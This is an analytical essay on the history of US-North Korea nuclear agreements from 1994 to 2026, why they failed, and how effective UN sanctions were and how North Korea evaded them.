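North Korea and the United States made four main agreements on the North's nuclear programme, in 1994, 2005, 2012 and 2018. Four other governments also joined the 2005 agreement. Political deals twice brought inspectors back to work at Yongbyon, in 1994 and 2007. Both sides broke promises, and analysts still disagree about whether better American decisions would have kept the arsenal small.

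### The Agreed Framework

In June 1994, while Washington was reviewing military options, former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and Kim Il-sung agreed to freeze Yongbyon. Kim died in July, but North Korea's negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva that October. Under its terms (IAEA, *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, 1994), North Korea would give up its three graphite reactors, one running and two under construction, and get two light-water reactors in return. Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but North Korea could not have separated it without extensively modifying its reprocessing plant.

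| When | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes the graphite reactors and related plants and lets the IAEA monitor them | |
| Within three months | Reduces barriers to trade and investment | Reduce the same barriers; begin oil deliveries, which rise to 500,000 tonnes a year |
| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Satisfies the IAEA about all its nuclear material, past and present | Complete "a significant portion" of the reactor project |
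| By the target date of 2003 | Finishes dismantling the frozen plants as the new reactors are completed | Complete two reactors with about 2,000 megawatts of electricity |

The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons, and the two governments agreed to open liaison offices in each other's capitals.

Neither side trusted the other, so each kept some leverage. North Korea still had its plants and 8,000 spent fuel rods, and could restart work if the Americans stopped their aid. The Americans could withhold key parts of the promised reactors until North Korea had accounted for its past nuclear work. But this meant inspectors had to wait years to settle the 1992 discrepancy over North Korea's plutonium.

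The freeze itself went well. *A technical and political history of North Korea's nuclear program* (Hecker, Carlin and Serbin, 2018) describes how IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously, put locks and seals on key equipment and monitored some of it remotely. The spent fuel was corroding in its pond, so between 1996 and 2000 an American team packed the rods into steel canisters.

The United States carried out its side of the agreement more slowly. Elections in November 1994, weeks after the signing, brought many conservative opponents of the deal into Congress, and they obstructed it. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors and supply the oil. KEDO was due to deliver 50,000 tonnes of oil in 1995 and 500,000 a year from 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).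 By 2000 people expected the first reactor in 2007, four years late. The liaison offices never opened, and the United States agreed to lift some sanctions only in September 1999, in return for a halt to North Korea's long-range missile tests.

The deal also survived a false alarm. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was hiding a reactor inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of talks, North Korea let in an American team, which found no sign of nuclear work. North Korea had refused a similar request from inspectors in 1993, before the deal, so having a deal to protect may have made it more willing to allow access.

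### What the freeze bought

In *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*, Albright and Higgins (2000) calculated how much plutonium North Korea might have made without the freeze. They assumed that all three of its graphite reactors could have been making weapon-grade plutonium by about 2000. Together the reactors would have produced 210 to 280 kg a year, for a total of 1,700 to 2,400 kg by 2007. That is enough for about 350 to 500 bombs at 5 kg each.

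These figures are probably much too high. The reprocessing plant could separate 60 to 70 kg a year, and a second line would have doubled that, so North Korea would have needed still more capacity to separate all the plutonium. Its economy was also collapsing in the mid-1990s, and it might never have finished the largest reactor.

The table stops at the end of 2002, when the freeze ended. The first row uses the small reactor's output of about 6 kg a year. The second adds the 50-megawatt reactor, which has a heat output of about 200 megawatts and would have made about 49 kg a year by the same formula. The third row is Albright and Higgins's totals for 2007 minus four years of production.

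| Without the freeze | Plutonium by the end of 2002 | Bombs at 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 5-megawatt reactor runs | 50 kg | 10 |
| The 50-megawatt reactor also runs from 1999 | 250 kg | 50 |
| All three run as Albright and Higgins assumed | 860 to 1,280 kg | 170 to 260 |

The true figure is probably between those in the first two rows, and even the first is more plutonium than North Korea is thought to have now. Some of the benefit outlasted the deal. In 2004, North Korean officials told Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, that they could not salvage the largest reactor, and in 2006 they told him that they had abandoned both unfinished reactors.

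The freeze only postponed the use of plutonium that already existed. The stored fuel, which stayed in North Korea, held another 25 to 30 kg, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework*. The freeze also did nothing to stop enrichment or work on bomb design, which needs no reactor.

### The confrontation over enrichment

The Agreed Framework does not mention enrichment, but it commits North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment plants. A secret enrichment plant would therefore still have broken the deal.

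Relations were at their best in October 2000, when a North Korean marshal visited President Clinton and the two governments declared that neither had "hostile intent" towards the other. The Bush administration took office three months later with several officials who wanted to end the Agreed Framework. In January 2002 Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and a Pentagon review listed it among possible targets for American nuclear weapons. That listing was hard to reconcile with the assurances the United States had promised in 1994.

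On 3 October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, arrived in Pyongyang with intelligence about a secret enrichment programme and instructions to state the American position and leave. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) reports Kelly's account that First Vice Foreign Minister Kang Sok Ju admitted the programme existed. North Korean officials told Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, that Kang had instead asserted a right to nuclear weapons and then refused to confirm or deny having a programme. Kelly and others on his team rejected this version and had no doubt that they had heard an admission.

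The intelligence was also disputed. According to the Arms Control Association, the American negotiator Christopher Hill said in 2007 that North Korea had bought parts for enrichment but that Washington did not know how far it had got. Joseph DeTrani, the senior intelligence official for North Korea, said the agencies had "at least moderate" confidence that the effort was continuing. Intelligence officials then told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that their assessment had not changed and that the evidence for purchases in 2002 was clear. *Did North Korea Cheat?* argued the sceptical case and warned against acting on a worst-case reading of limited intelligence.

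The accusation was right in substance. Hecker and his Stanford colleagues think that A. Q. Khan's two dozen centrifuges arrived around 1998, that North Korean technicians then trained at his laboratory, and that North Korea shipped 1.6 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride to Libya in 2001. All of this happened before Bush's "axis of evil" speech, and most of it before he took office. It is still unknown how close the programme was to producing weapon-grade uranium.

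Ending the freeze may not have been a sensible response to the uranium programme. The Americans did not know the programme's size, and in reacting to it they gave up control of plutonium they had already counted. In November Kim Jong Il sent a message proposing to repair relations, and the White House rejected it immediately. Under American pressure, KEDO suspended oil deliveries from December. North Korea had warned that without the oil it would end the freeze, and on 27 December it told the inspectors to leave. By the end of June 2003 it had reprocessed all 8,000 fuel rods. Hecker and colleagues estimate that its plutonium stock grew from at most a few kilograms to between 20 and 30 kg, enough for four to six bombs.

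### A withdrawal on one day's notice

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. Article X of the treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it owed only one more day because it had served the rest in 1993, before suspending its first withdrawal (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005).

The argument is weak because Article X makes no provision for pausing a notice and resuming it a decade later. A notice must also give reasons, and the 1993 one had cited that year's American-South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged bias. North Korea might have made a better case in 2003 by citing Bush's threats, but that would have required a new notice.

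Even if the old notice was invalid, the January announcement could count as a new one, with the notice period ending on 10 April 2003. VOA reported that when that date passed, the Japanese government still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the withdrawal procedure. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, the three governments that keep the treaty's official records, the United States, Russia and Britain, have issued no statement declaring that North Korea has left. At later treaty meetings, the chair held on to North Korea's nameplate so that members did not have to decide whether the country was still a party.

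The dispute over whether the withdrawal was valid affects whether North Korea must still admit inspectors. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, from the American Society of International Law, cites Article 26 of the country's safeguards agreement, which keeps the agreement in force only while North Korea is a member of the treaty. If the withdrawal was invalid, North Korea still has to admit inspectors, and every warhead it has breaches the treaty.

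Nobody enforced either view. In 1993 most of the Security Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons, but China's opposition reduced the resolution to a request, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. In 2003 the Council made no decision on the withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* noted that North Korea's announcement claimed "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" at that stage, but a year later its scientists showed Hecker a piece of plutonium metal.

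### The 2005 statement and a bank in Macau

China brought the two governments back together in the six-party talks, which also included South Korea, Japan and Russia. After two years of talks, the six governments issued a joint statement on 19 September 2005. North Korea committed to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and to return to the NPT and to inspections. The United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea. The other governments agreed to discuss providing North Korea with a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". The statement set no timetable and left verification for later.

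The joint statement began to fail within a day. Hill played down the reactor in his closing remarks, and North Korea answered that it would dismantle nothing until it had one. Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. Hecker and colleagues wrongly place this within hours of the statement. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere became afraid to handle North Korea's money.

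North Korea refused to resume serious talks until it got the money back. The Treasury may have had good grounds for its case against the bank, but pursuing it at that moment harmed Washington's interests far more than withholding $25 million helped them. Neither side had started to carry out the statement, so there had been nothing to inspect under it. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested its first nuclear device, which was only partly successful and yielded less than one kiloton. The United States then moved quickly to open direct talks, which it had declined when North Korea invited Hill to Pyongyang in June. North Korean officials could reasonably have concluded that testing was a better way to get talks than waiting.

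### Disablement and the argument over samples

In February 2007 the six governments agreed on steps to carry out the 2005 statement. North Korea would shut down and disable the plants at Yongbyon and declare its nuclear activities, in return for energy aid and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Disabling the plants meant removing equipment so that they would be slow to restart, but not demolishing them.

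North Korea did not begin the shutdown until it received the Banco Delta Asia money in June 2007. In July IAEA inspectors confirmed the shutdown of five facilities and applied seals. An American team stayed at the site almost continuously to monitor the disablement. Hecker visited in February 2008 and found the steps serious but quickly reversible. In May North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records for the reactor and the reprocessing plant, and American analysts found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper. In June it delivered its declaration and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign journalists.

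President Bush had promised to take North Korea off the terrorism list once it delivered the declaration. In August his administration added the condition that North Korea first accept a strong system of verification. North Korea stopped disablement and in September asked the IAEA to remove its seals and surveillance equipment from the reprocessing plant. In October the administration took the country off the list after all, relying on an oral understanding about verification, but North Korea then denied having agreed to let inspectors take samples.

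Hecker and colleagues blame the United States for changing the terms after the agreement. They are right about the order of events, since the declaration was supposed to be enough. But samples had exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992, and nobody could have checked the new one without samples. The negotiators had put off verification, the hardest question, to get Yongbyon shut, and it stayed shut for nearly two years.

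Kim Jong Il also had a severe stroke in mid-August 2008. Hecker and colleagues think the stroke may have mattered more than the argument over the list. On their reading, officials feared foreigners would exploit the succession, and decided they needed a second test to prove the bomb worked. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. North Korea then told the inspectors to leave for the last time, and carried out the second test in May.

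### The Leap Day deal

On 29 February 2012 the two governments announced another agreement, in separate statements that differed slightly. North Korea would suspend nuclear activity at Yongbyon, let the IAEA verify this, and stop testing nuclear devices and missiles. The United States would send 240,000 tonnes of food aid.

North Korea had not explicitly promised to stop launching satellites. But a satellite launcher uses much the same technology as a long-range missile, so American officials regarded a launch as a violation. Within weeks North Korea announced a satellite launch for April. President Obama sent a secret mission to Pyongyang to prevent it, but North Korea went ahead on 13 April. The rocket failed, and Washington cancelled the deal. Inspectors never arrived and no food was delivered.

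Hecker and colleagues call this an important lost opportunity. At the time North Korea probably had a few tens of kilograms of plutonium and a similar amount of highly enriched uranium, its reactor was idle, and it had no successful long-range missile. Inspectors would have entered the Yongbyon centrifuge hall and prevented it from making weapon-grade uranium. Hecker and colleagues accept that some enrichment could have continued at a hidden site. That site was probably Kangson, whose hall was twice the size of Yongbyon's, so the deal would have stopped less enrichment than it appeared to.

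### Singapore and Hanoi

By the end of 2017 North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile and a nuclear device of 200 to 250 kilotons. In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, and on 12 June he met Donald Trump in Singapore. They pledged to build new relations and a lasting peace, and Kim committed to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". Their statement did not define denuclearisation, set a date or mention inspectors. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

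Hecker, Carlin and Serbin (2019), in *Key Takeaways from 2018 update of North Korea nuclear history study*, credit the summit with greatly reducing the risk of war. They attribute the lack of progress afterwards partly to Washington insisting on denuclearisation while keeping sanctions in place.

At the second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from the main UN sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more sites included and left without a deal. In *Missed Opportunities With North Korea*, Squassoni (2023) traces the failure to disagreement over what counted as part of Yongbyon.

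The offer would have limited plutonium production more than uranium enrichment. Yongbyon had the country's only known plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant. By Lair and Lewis's figures, it also had about 54 per cent of the known enrichment capacity in 2019, and Kangson had the rest. A deal limited to Yongbyon would have left North Korea able to make about 73 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. North Korea has since roughly doubled its total enrichment capacity.

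### Did North Korea ever mean to disarm?

Sceptics of diplomacy think that North Korea never intended to give up the bomb and negotiated to gain money and time. They can point to its false declaration in 1992, and to its centrifuge purchases, which increased from 1998 to 2000 while relations with Washington were improving. In September 2000, weeks before a North Korean marshal visited the White House, North Korea was shipping uranium hexafluoride to Libya. It is also believed to have agreed that year to build a plutonium reactor for Syria. It announced a satellite launch weeks after the Leap Day deal, and it fought hardest against inspections that could have revealed what it had.

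In his 2023 book *Hinge Points*, Hecker argues that North Korea always pursued both weapons and negotiations, giving priority to one or the other as circumstances changed. He counts at least six moments when a different American choice could have changed the outcome. Squassoni's review identifies five: the end of the Agreed Framework in 2002, the undermining of the 2005 statement, the Leap Day deal in 2012, the rejection of North Korea's January 2015 offer to suspend nuclear tests if the United States suspended its military exercises with South Korea, and the Hanoi summit. North Korea carried out three more nuclear tests after the 2015 offer.

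Hecker considers the first of these the most damaging. Responsible Statecraft's *Failure of US North Korea policy is a bipartisan affair* (2023) quotes his verdict on John Bolton, the Bush official who had wanted to smash the Agreed Framework: "Bolton's hammer gave us the North's bombs." Hecker criticises Obama nearly as harshly, blaming him for three of the six missed chances.

His case is strongest where inspectors were present. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea kept to it even while cheating on enrichment. His case is weaker for the later deals, because by then North Korea had a hidden enrichment plant that none of them would have covered. His colour-coded history of the programme also relies on the judgement of its three authors, who rate each year's diplomacy without giving references for individual claims. They had unusual access and expertise, but nobody can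 test whether different officials in 2002 would have changed the outcome.

The two readings are easier to reconcile than their proponents tend to suggest. A government that never intended to give up its last bomb might still have accepted a limit on how many it built, if it was offered enough in return. Hecker's main complaint, that Washington rejected useful limits because they fell short of disarmament, would hold even if the sceptics were right about Kim Jong Il's intentions. *DPRK History*, the page on the same study from Stanford's CISAC, accordingly proposes a path to denuclearisation that starts with halting testing, production and exports.

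### Promises that a disarmed country cannot enforce

Even sincere negotiators would have faced a deeper difficulty, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer a deal to no deal, but one of them cannot make its promise believable. A country that disarms gives up its bombs at once, in return for benefits that arrive over many years. After that, the other side has less reason to keep providing them, and the disarmed country has lost its leverage.

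Let K be what keeping the bomb is worth to a government, B what disarming is worth if the other side keeps its promises, L what it is worth if the other side breaks them, and p the chance that it keeps them. The government should disarm only if

p × B + (1 − p) × L > K

which is the same as

p > (K − L) / (B − L)

Suppose K is 80, B is 100 and L is 0. The government then needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the promise will be kept. If a broken promise could mean invasion and the leader's death, L might be −400, and the government would have to be more than 96 per cent sure. Raising the reward, B, by half to 150 lowers that threshold only to about 87 per cent. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why offering more oil or food does little to persuade a leader who is afraid of being overthrown.

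American promises were especially hard to believe because elections could replace the people who had to keep them. The Agreed Framework was not a treaty, so the Senate never voted on it. One president's envoy signed it, a hostile Congress delayed it and the next president abandoned it. North Korea's promises were also hard to believe, because it could collect the agreement's benefits while keeping a hidden stock of nuclear material, and Washington had good reason to suspect it of doing so.

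Negotiators can reduce the problem by dividing a deal into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. The Agreed Framework did this well for the freeze. But this method cannot make the last step safe, because a government that has handed over its remaining bombs has nothing left to withhold.

### Libya and Ukraine

North Korean officials cite Libya as a reason not to disarm. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme, and the United States flew the equipment out the next year. Sanctions ended and diplomatic relations resumed. In 2011 the United States, Britain and France led an air campaign in support of a rebellion against him, and the rebels killed him that October.

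A few days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick, in which the Americans used promises of security and better relations to disarm a country before invading it. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, its state media said that Gaddafi and Iraq's Saddam Hussein had been destroyed because they had given up their nuclear programmes. In 2018 Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. North Korea reacted so angrily that Trump briefly cancelled the Singapore summit.

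Libya is weaker evidence than North Korea claims. Gaddafi had no bomb and had never got a cascade of centrifuges working, so he probably would not have had a bomb by 2011. He received most of the economic and diplomatic benefits he had been offered, and nobody had promised to protect him from his own people. North Korea had tested two bombs before he fell, so his fate cannot explain why it built them, but it helps explain why later offers have been so unpersuasive. A leader in Kim Jong Un's position would notice that governments that had welcomed Gaddafi back attacked him about seven years after he disarmed.

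Ukraine is a better example of the commitment problem in one respect, because one of the governments that made the promise broke it. In December 1994, six weeks after the Agreed Framework, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine was giving up about 1,900 strategic warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its territory. In return, the three countries promised to respect its borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if a dispute arose. They did not promise to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

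The comparison has limits, since Moscow had kept control of the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons. Ukraine did receive the reactor fuel and financial help it had been promised, but Russia broke the promise that mattered most to Ukraine's survival.

Pyongyang may well have concluded privately that giving up nuclear weapons left Ukraine vulnerable, but it seems to have made much less use of Ukraine than of Libya in its public case for keeping its own. This is probably because Russia is its ally, and North Korean soldiers have fought on the Russian side. In 2022 North Korea's foreign ministry blamed the war on American and Western policy. In April 2023 Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior party official, attacked Ukrainian calls for nuclear weapons as a dangerous ambition.

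### Permanent nuclear status and the Shenzhen summit

North Korea no longer offers to disarm in return for any concessions. According to the Congressional Research Service, a report on the ruling party's 2026 congress called the country's position as a nuclear weapons state "irreversible and permanent". In June the foreign ministry called denuclearisation "an irreversibly finalised matter", AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026) reported. In September Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son-gyong told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally", according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026).

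North Korea has not ruled out talks. On 4 November Kim Yo Jong said dialogue with Washington was still an option for peace, but that everything else depended on America ending its "hostile policy", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Wants Kim Jong Un Talks*. She gave the demand for denuclearisation as one example of that policy.

Trump attended the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, on 18 and 19 November and suggested several times that Kim might come. An American official had already told reporters that there were "no plans at all" for engagement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump floats Kim summit in China* (2026), and South Korean officials saw no sign of preparations. Kim did not attend. On his way home, Trump told NBC that the schedule had been too full, as VietnamPlus' *Tổng thống Mỹ xác nhận không gặp nhà lãnh đạo Triều Tiên* reported. The White House says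 the two will talk "when the time is right", as quoted in Fakti's *Trump*.

No contact had been announced by late November. Six days after the summit ended, Kim toured his nuclear plants and called the weapons an "absolutely irreversible choice" for as long as hostile powers had them too. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University in South Korea, told reporters that Kim had not ruled out talks but was demanding more, and would now negotiate only as one nuclear state with another, according to The Korea Times.

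Such talks could at most produce a cap on the arsenal, which is roughly what Hecker thinks Washington should have settled for when the arsenal was much smaller. South Korean experts worry that if Trump traded sanctions relief for limits on the missiles that can reach the United States, North Korea could keep the short-range ones aimed at Seoul. Lim also expects that Trump would need Congress to approve such a deal, and the membership of Congress changes on 3 January 2027.

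## Sanctions and the states that weakened them

Relief from sanctions is the main thing the United States could offer North Korea in return for a cap on its arsenal. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after the UN imposed sanctions over its first one in 2006, which has given sanctions a poor reputation. But the threat of sanctions may have been enough to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons.

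### The countries nobody had to punish

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the usual way of judging sanctions is misleading. A government that expects sanctions and would suffer badly from them drops the idea of a bomb before anyone has a reason to punish it. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that can bear sanctions, so imposing them rarely changes their minds. Researchers call this a selection effect.

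Suppose twenty governments want a bomb and fifteen of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions persuades those fifteen to give up the idea. The other five start work, and US sanctions fail to stop them. Someone who counted only the sanctions imposed would find no successes in five attempts, although the threat had stopped fifteen of the twenty governments.

Miller tested the argument on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, on his own list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The American threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made them mandatory. He found that countries that depend on the United States for trade, aid or military protection have since been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Sanctions imposed on programmes already under way have mostly failed.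 According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller counted 22 cases of sanctions against an existing programme, of which three succeeded. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a set of reviews of the book, Matthew Fuhrmann points out that imposed sanctions can still work on a government that misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American sanctions laws existed, and Iraq and Iran faced much broader sanctions than they had probably expected.

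The timing makes Miller's explanation hard to separate from others. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports in the same years. Fuhrmann adds that the NPT had come into force in 1970, which may have changed every government's calculations, whether or not it had joined. Miller accounted for whether each country had ratified the treaty, and the link between dependence and restraint remained. He is probably right that the threat deterred some governments, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

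North Korea was never likely to be one of them. It had no American aid or troops to lose and hardly any American trade.

### When cheating does not pay

The calculation facing a government that is thinking of cheating is simple in outline. Let p be the chance that others catch it in time to act, S the penalty it would actually suffer, and G what it would gain by cheating. Cheating fails to pay when

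p × S > G

Suppose a government would gain 50 by cheating, the penalty is 100, and the chance of being caught is 90 per cent. The expected penalty is 90, so the government does better to comply. If a friendly neighbour then makes up enough of the losses to reduce the penalty to 40, the expected penalty falls to 36 and the government does better to cheat. Better inspection would not change this, because even certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to 40, which is still less than the gain.

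A government must also believe that it can avoid the penalty by complying. Miller makes this point in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. If q is the chance of suffering the same penalty in spite of complying, the condition becomes

(p − q) × S > G

With the original penalty of 100 and q at 50 per cent, the left side is only 40, so it is again in a state's interest to cheat. Miller thinks the United States has been raising q for decades. Iraq dismantled its illegal weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although there was evidence that Iran was complying.

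North Korea faced a high chance of being caught. Inspectors had evidence against it in 1992, fourteen years before its first test, and American intelligence found the enrichment programme in 2002. Its leaders also saw a very large gain in having the bomb, because they thought it would protect them from invasion. The penalty was the one factor that other governments could still have changed.

After the IAEA referred North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, China signalled that it would not support sanctions, and it obstructed American efforts to arrange them that winter and the next spring, according to Miller and Narang's *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018). The Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, thirteen years after the referral, when North Korea already had enough plutonium for several bombs.

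### From luxury goods to oil

The table lists the most important UN sanctions resolutions. China and Russia voted for all of them.

| Resolution | Date | What led to it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury imports |
| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Wider arms embargo; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
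| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Ban on coal and iron exports, except for "livelihood" purposes |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Cap on coal exports of about $400 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever was lower |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Two long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined fuel imports of 2 million barrels a year |
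| 2397 | December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Caps of 500,000 barrels of refined fuel and 4 million barrels of crude oil a year; ban on importing industrial machinery |

For ten years the sanctions mainly targeted the weapons programmes, and ordinary trade continued. In 2006 China and Russia weakened the provisions on inspecting North Korean cargo. The 2016 exception for "livelihood" purposes then let Chinese buyers continue much as before, and North Korea sold China about $1.2 billion of coal that year. Resolution 2321 capped sales at roughly a third of that. *United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, 2375*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes coal as North Korea's largest source of foreign revenue when the Council banned coal exports altogether.

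The Council was more careful with oil. The last cap on refined fuel was meant to stop nearly 90 per cent of such exports to North Korea, according to Reuters' *South Korea weighs support for tougher sanctions on North as it seeks* (2017). But the crude oil cap was close to what China was already thought to be sending through its pipeline, so it mostly prevented an increase. In a late concession, the negotiators also gave host countries 24 months instead of 12 to send home North Korean workers, whose wages go largely to the state.

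### What the sanctions cost

The 2017 sanctions did hurt North Korea's economy. South Korea's trade promotion agency estimates that the North's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, and its total trade from $6.5 billion to $2.8 billion. According to South Korea's central bank, the North's economy grew by 3.9 per cent in 2016, then shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018. These are outsiders' estimates, since North Korea publishes almost no economic figures.

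Haggard and Zhang (2024), in *China-DPRK Trade*, report that trade fell from over 20 per cent of North Korea's national income in 2013 and 2014 to less than 5 per cent in 2020 and 2021. The later figures are less useful as a measure of sanctions because North Korea closed its border to people and goods in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19. Freight trains did not start running again until January 2022.

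It is unclear whether the sanctions brought Kim Jong Un to the 2018 summits. Keough and Szalwinski (2018), introducing a discussion of North Korea in *Asia Policy*, noted that weak enforcement and smuggling had reduced the sanctions' effect, and that the population was used to hardship. Kim's request in Hanoi for relief from the sanctions imposed since 2016 is the best evidence that sanctions gave Washington something to bargain with, but it is weaker evidence that they could have disarmed him. Miller and Narang think the strongest measures came too late, because no country has ever given up a home-built arsenal as large and sophisticated as North Korea's.

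### A programme under China's shelter

Vipin Narang calls North Korea's method "sheltered pursuit". A country that uses it develops a bomb under the protection of a great power, which may dislike the bomb but has other reasons to protect the country. North Korea had the Soviet Union's protection and later China's, much as Pakistan had America's while the Soviet army was in Afghanistan. The protector doesn't have to help with the bomb. China refused when North Korea asked it for help with nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

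The idea fits the diplomacy better than it fits the whole programme. Miller and Narang concede that North Korea's relations with China were often poor after the Cold War, and that it had to hide its enrichment plants as if it had no protector. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, did not meet Kim until 2018.

China feared that North Korea would collapse on its border, so the more damage a sanction could do, the less willing China was to enforce it. Kong (2022) writes in *Support from China* that China was reluctant to use its full economic leverage between 2006 and 2016, and shielded North Korea from the toughest UN measures. North Korea carried out five of its six nuclear tests in those years.

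Other countries' sanctions had meanwhile left China with nearly all the leverage over North Korea. In 2000 China, Japan and South Korea each accounted for about a fifth of North Korea's trade. Japan and South Korea gradually stopped trading with it, and by 2022 China's share was over 95 per cent. Japan and South Korea then had little trade left to threaten to cut, so further pressure depended almost entirely on China, which was the least willing to apply it.

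China applied some sanctions in 2016 and 2017, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell almost to zero. Haggard and Zhang think China probably regretted this after the Hanoi summit failed. Its relations with the United States were getting worse, and it became less willing to enforce measures it had voted for.

### Ships, fishing permits and stolen cryptocurrency

Tankers can evade the fuel cap by switching off their tracking signals and pumping fuel to North Korean ships at sea, so that no port records the delivery. China and Russia reported supplying about 18,000 tonnes of refined fuel for 2020, well within the cap. But a UN member, probably the United States, reported 121 further shipments to the UN's experts for the first nine months of that year.

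Because nobody knew how full the ships were, Haggard and Zhang quote a range of estimates, from 146,000 tonnes if each ship was a third full to almost 400,000 tonnes if each was 90% full. They convert these to 1.7 to 4.6 million barrels, which assumes too many barrels per tonne for petrol or diesel. At the usual rate of about 8 barrels per tonne, the estimates come to 1.2 to 3.2 million barrels, or two to six times the annual cap.

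Smuggling replaced North Korea's lost fuel much better than its lost income. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are South Korean researchers' estimates reported by Haggard and Zhang.

| Year | Smuggled coal exports | Smuggled fuel imports | Sales of fishing rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 0 | 60 |
| 2018 | 0 | 152 | 98 |
| 2019 | 116 | 226 | 246 |
| 2020 | 77 | 168 | 114 |
| 2021 | 5 | 35 | 14 |
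| **Total** | **209** | **581** | **532** |

Even in 2019, the best year for smuggling, North Korea earned about a tenth as much from smuggled coal as it had from legal sales to China in 2016. Fishing permits, sold mainly to Chinese boats, brought in more than smuggled coal did. Together, the two replaced only a small part of the lost export income.

North Korea raised much of the rest of its money online. The UN experts estimated in 2024 that its IT workers, who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities, earn between $250 million and $600 million a year. Its hackers steal far more. According to the FBI, they took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that they stole about $2 billion in all of 2025, and at least $6.75 billion over the years.

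The cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers stole in 2025 was worth about 70 per cent of the country's legal exports in 2016. North Korea keeps less than the full amount, because the brokers who launder the money take part of it and investigators freeze some. But stolen cryptocurrency doesn't have to pass through a port or a customs post, so the Security Council's bans on coal and textiles do nothing to stop this income.

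### The 2022 vetoes and the humanitarian objection

When the Council passed Resolution 2397 in 2017, it committed itself to restricting North Korea's oil imports further if the country tested another long-range missile. North Korea tested several in early 2022. That May the United States proposed lower caps of 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 of refined fuel. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the proposal, the first time either had vetoed sanctions on North Korea. The vetoes showed Kim that he could test missiles without new UN penalties.

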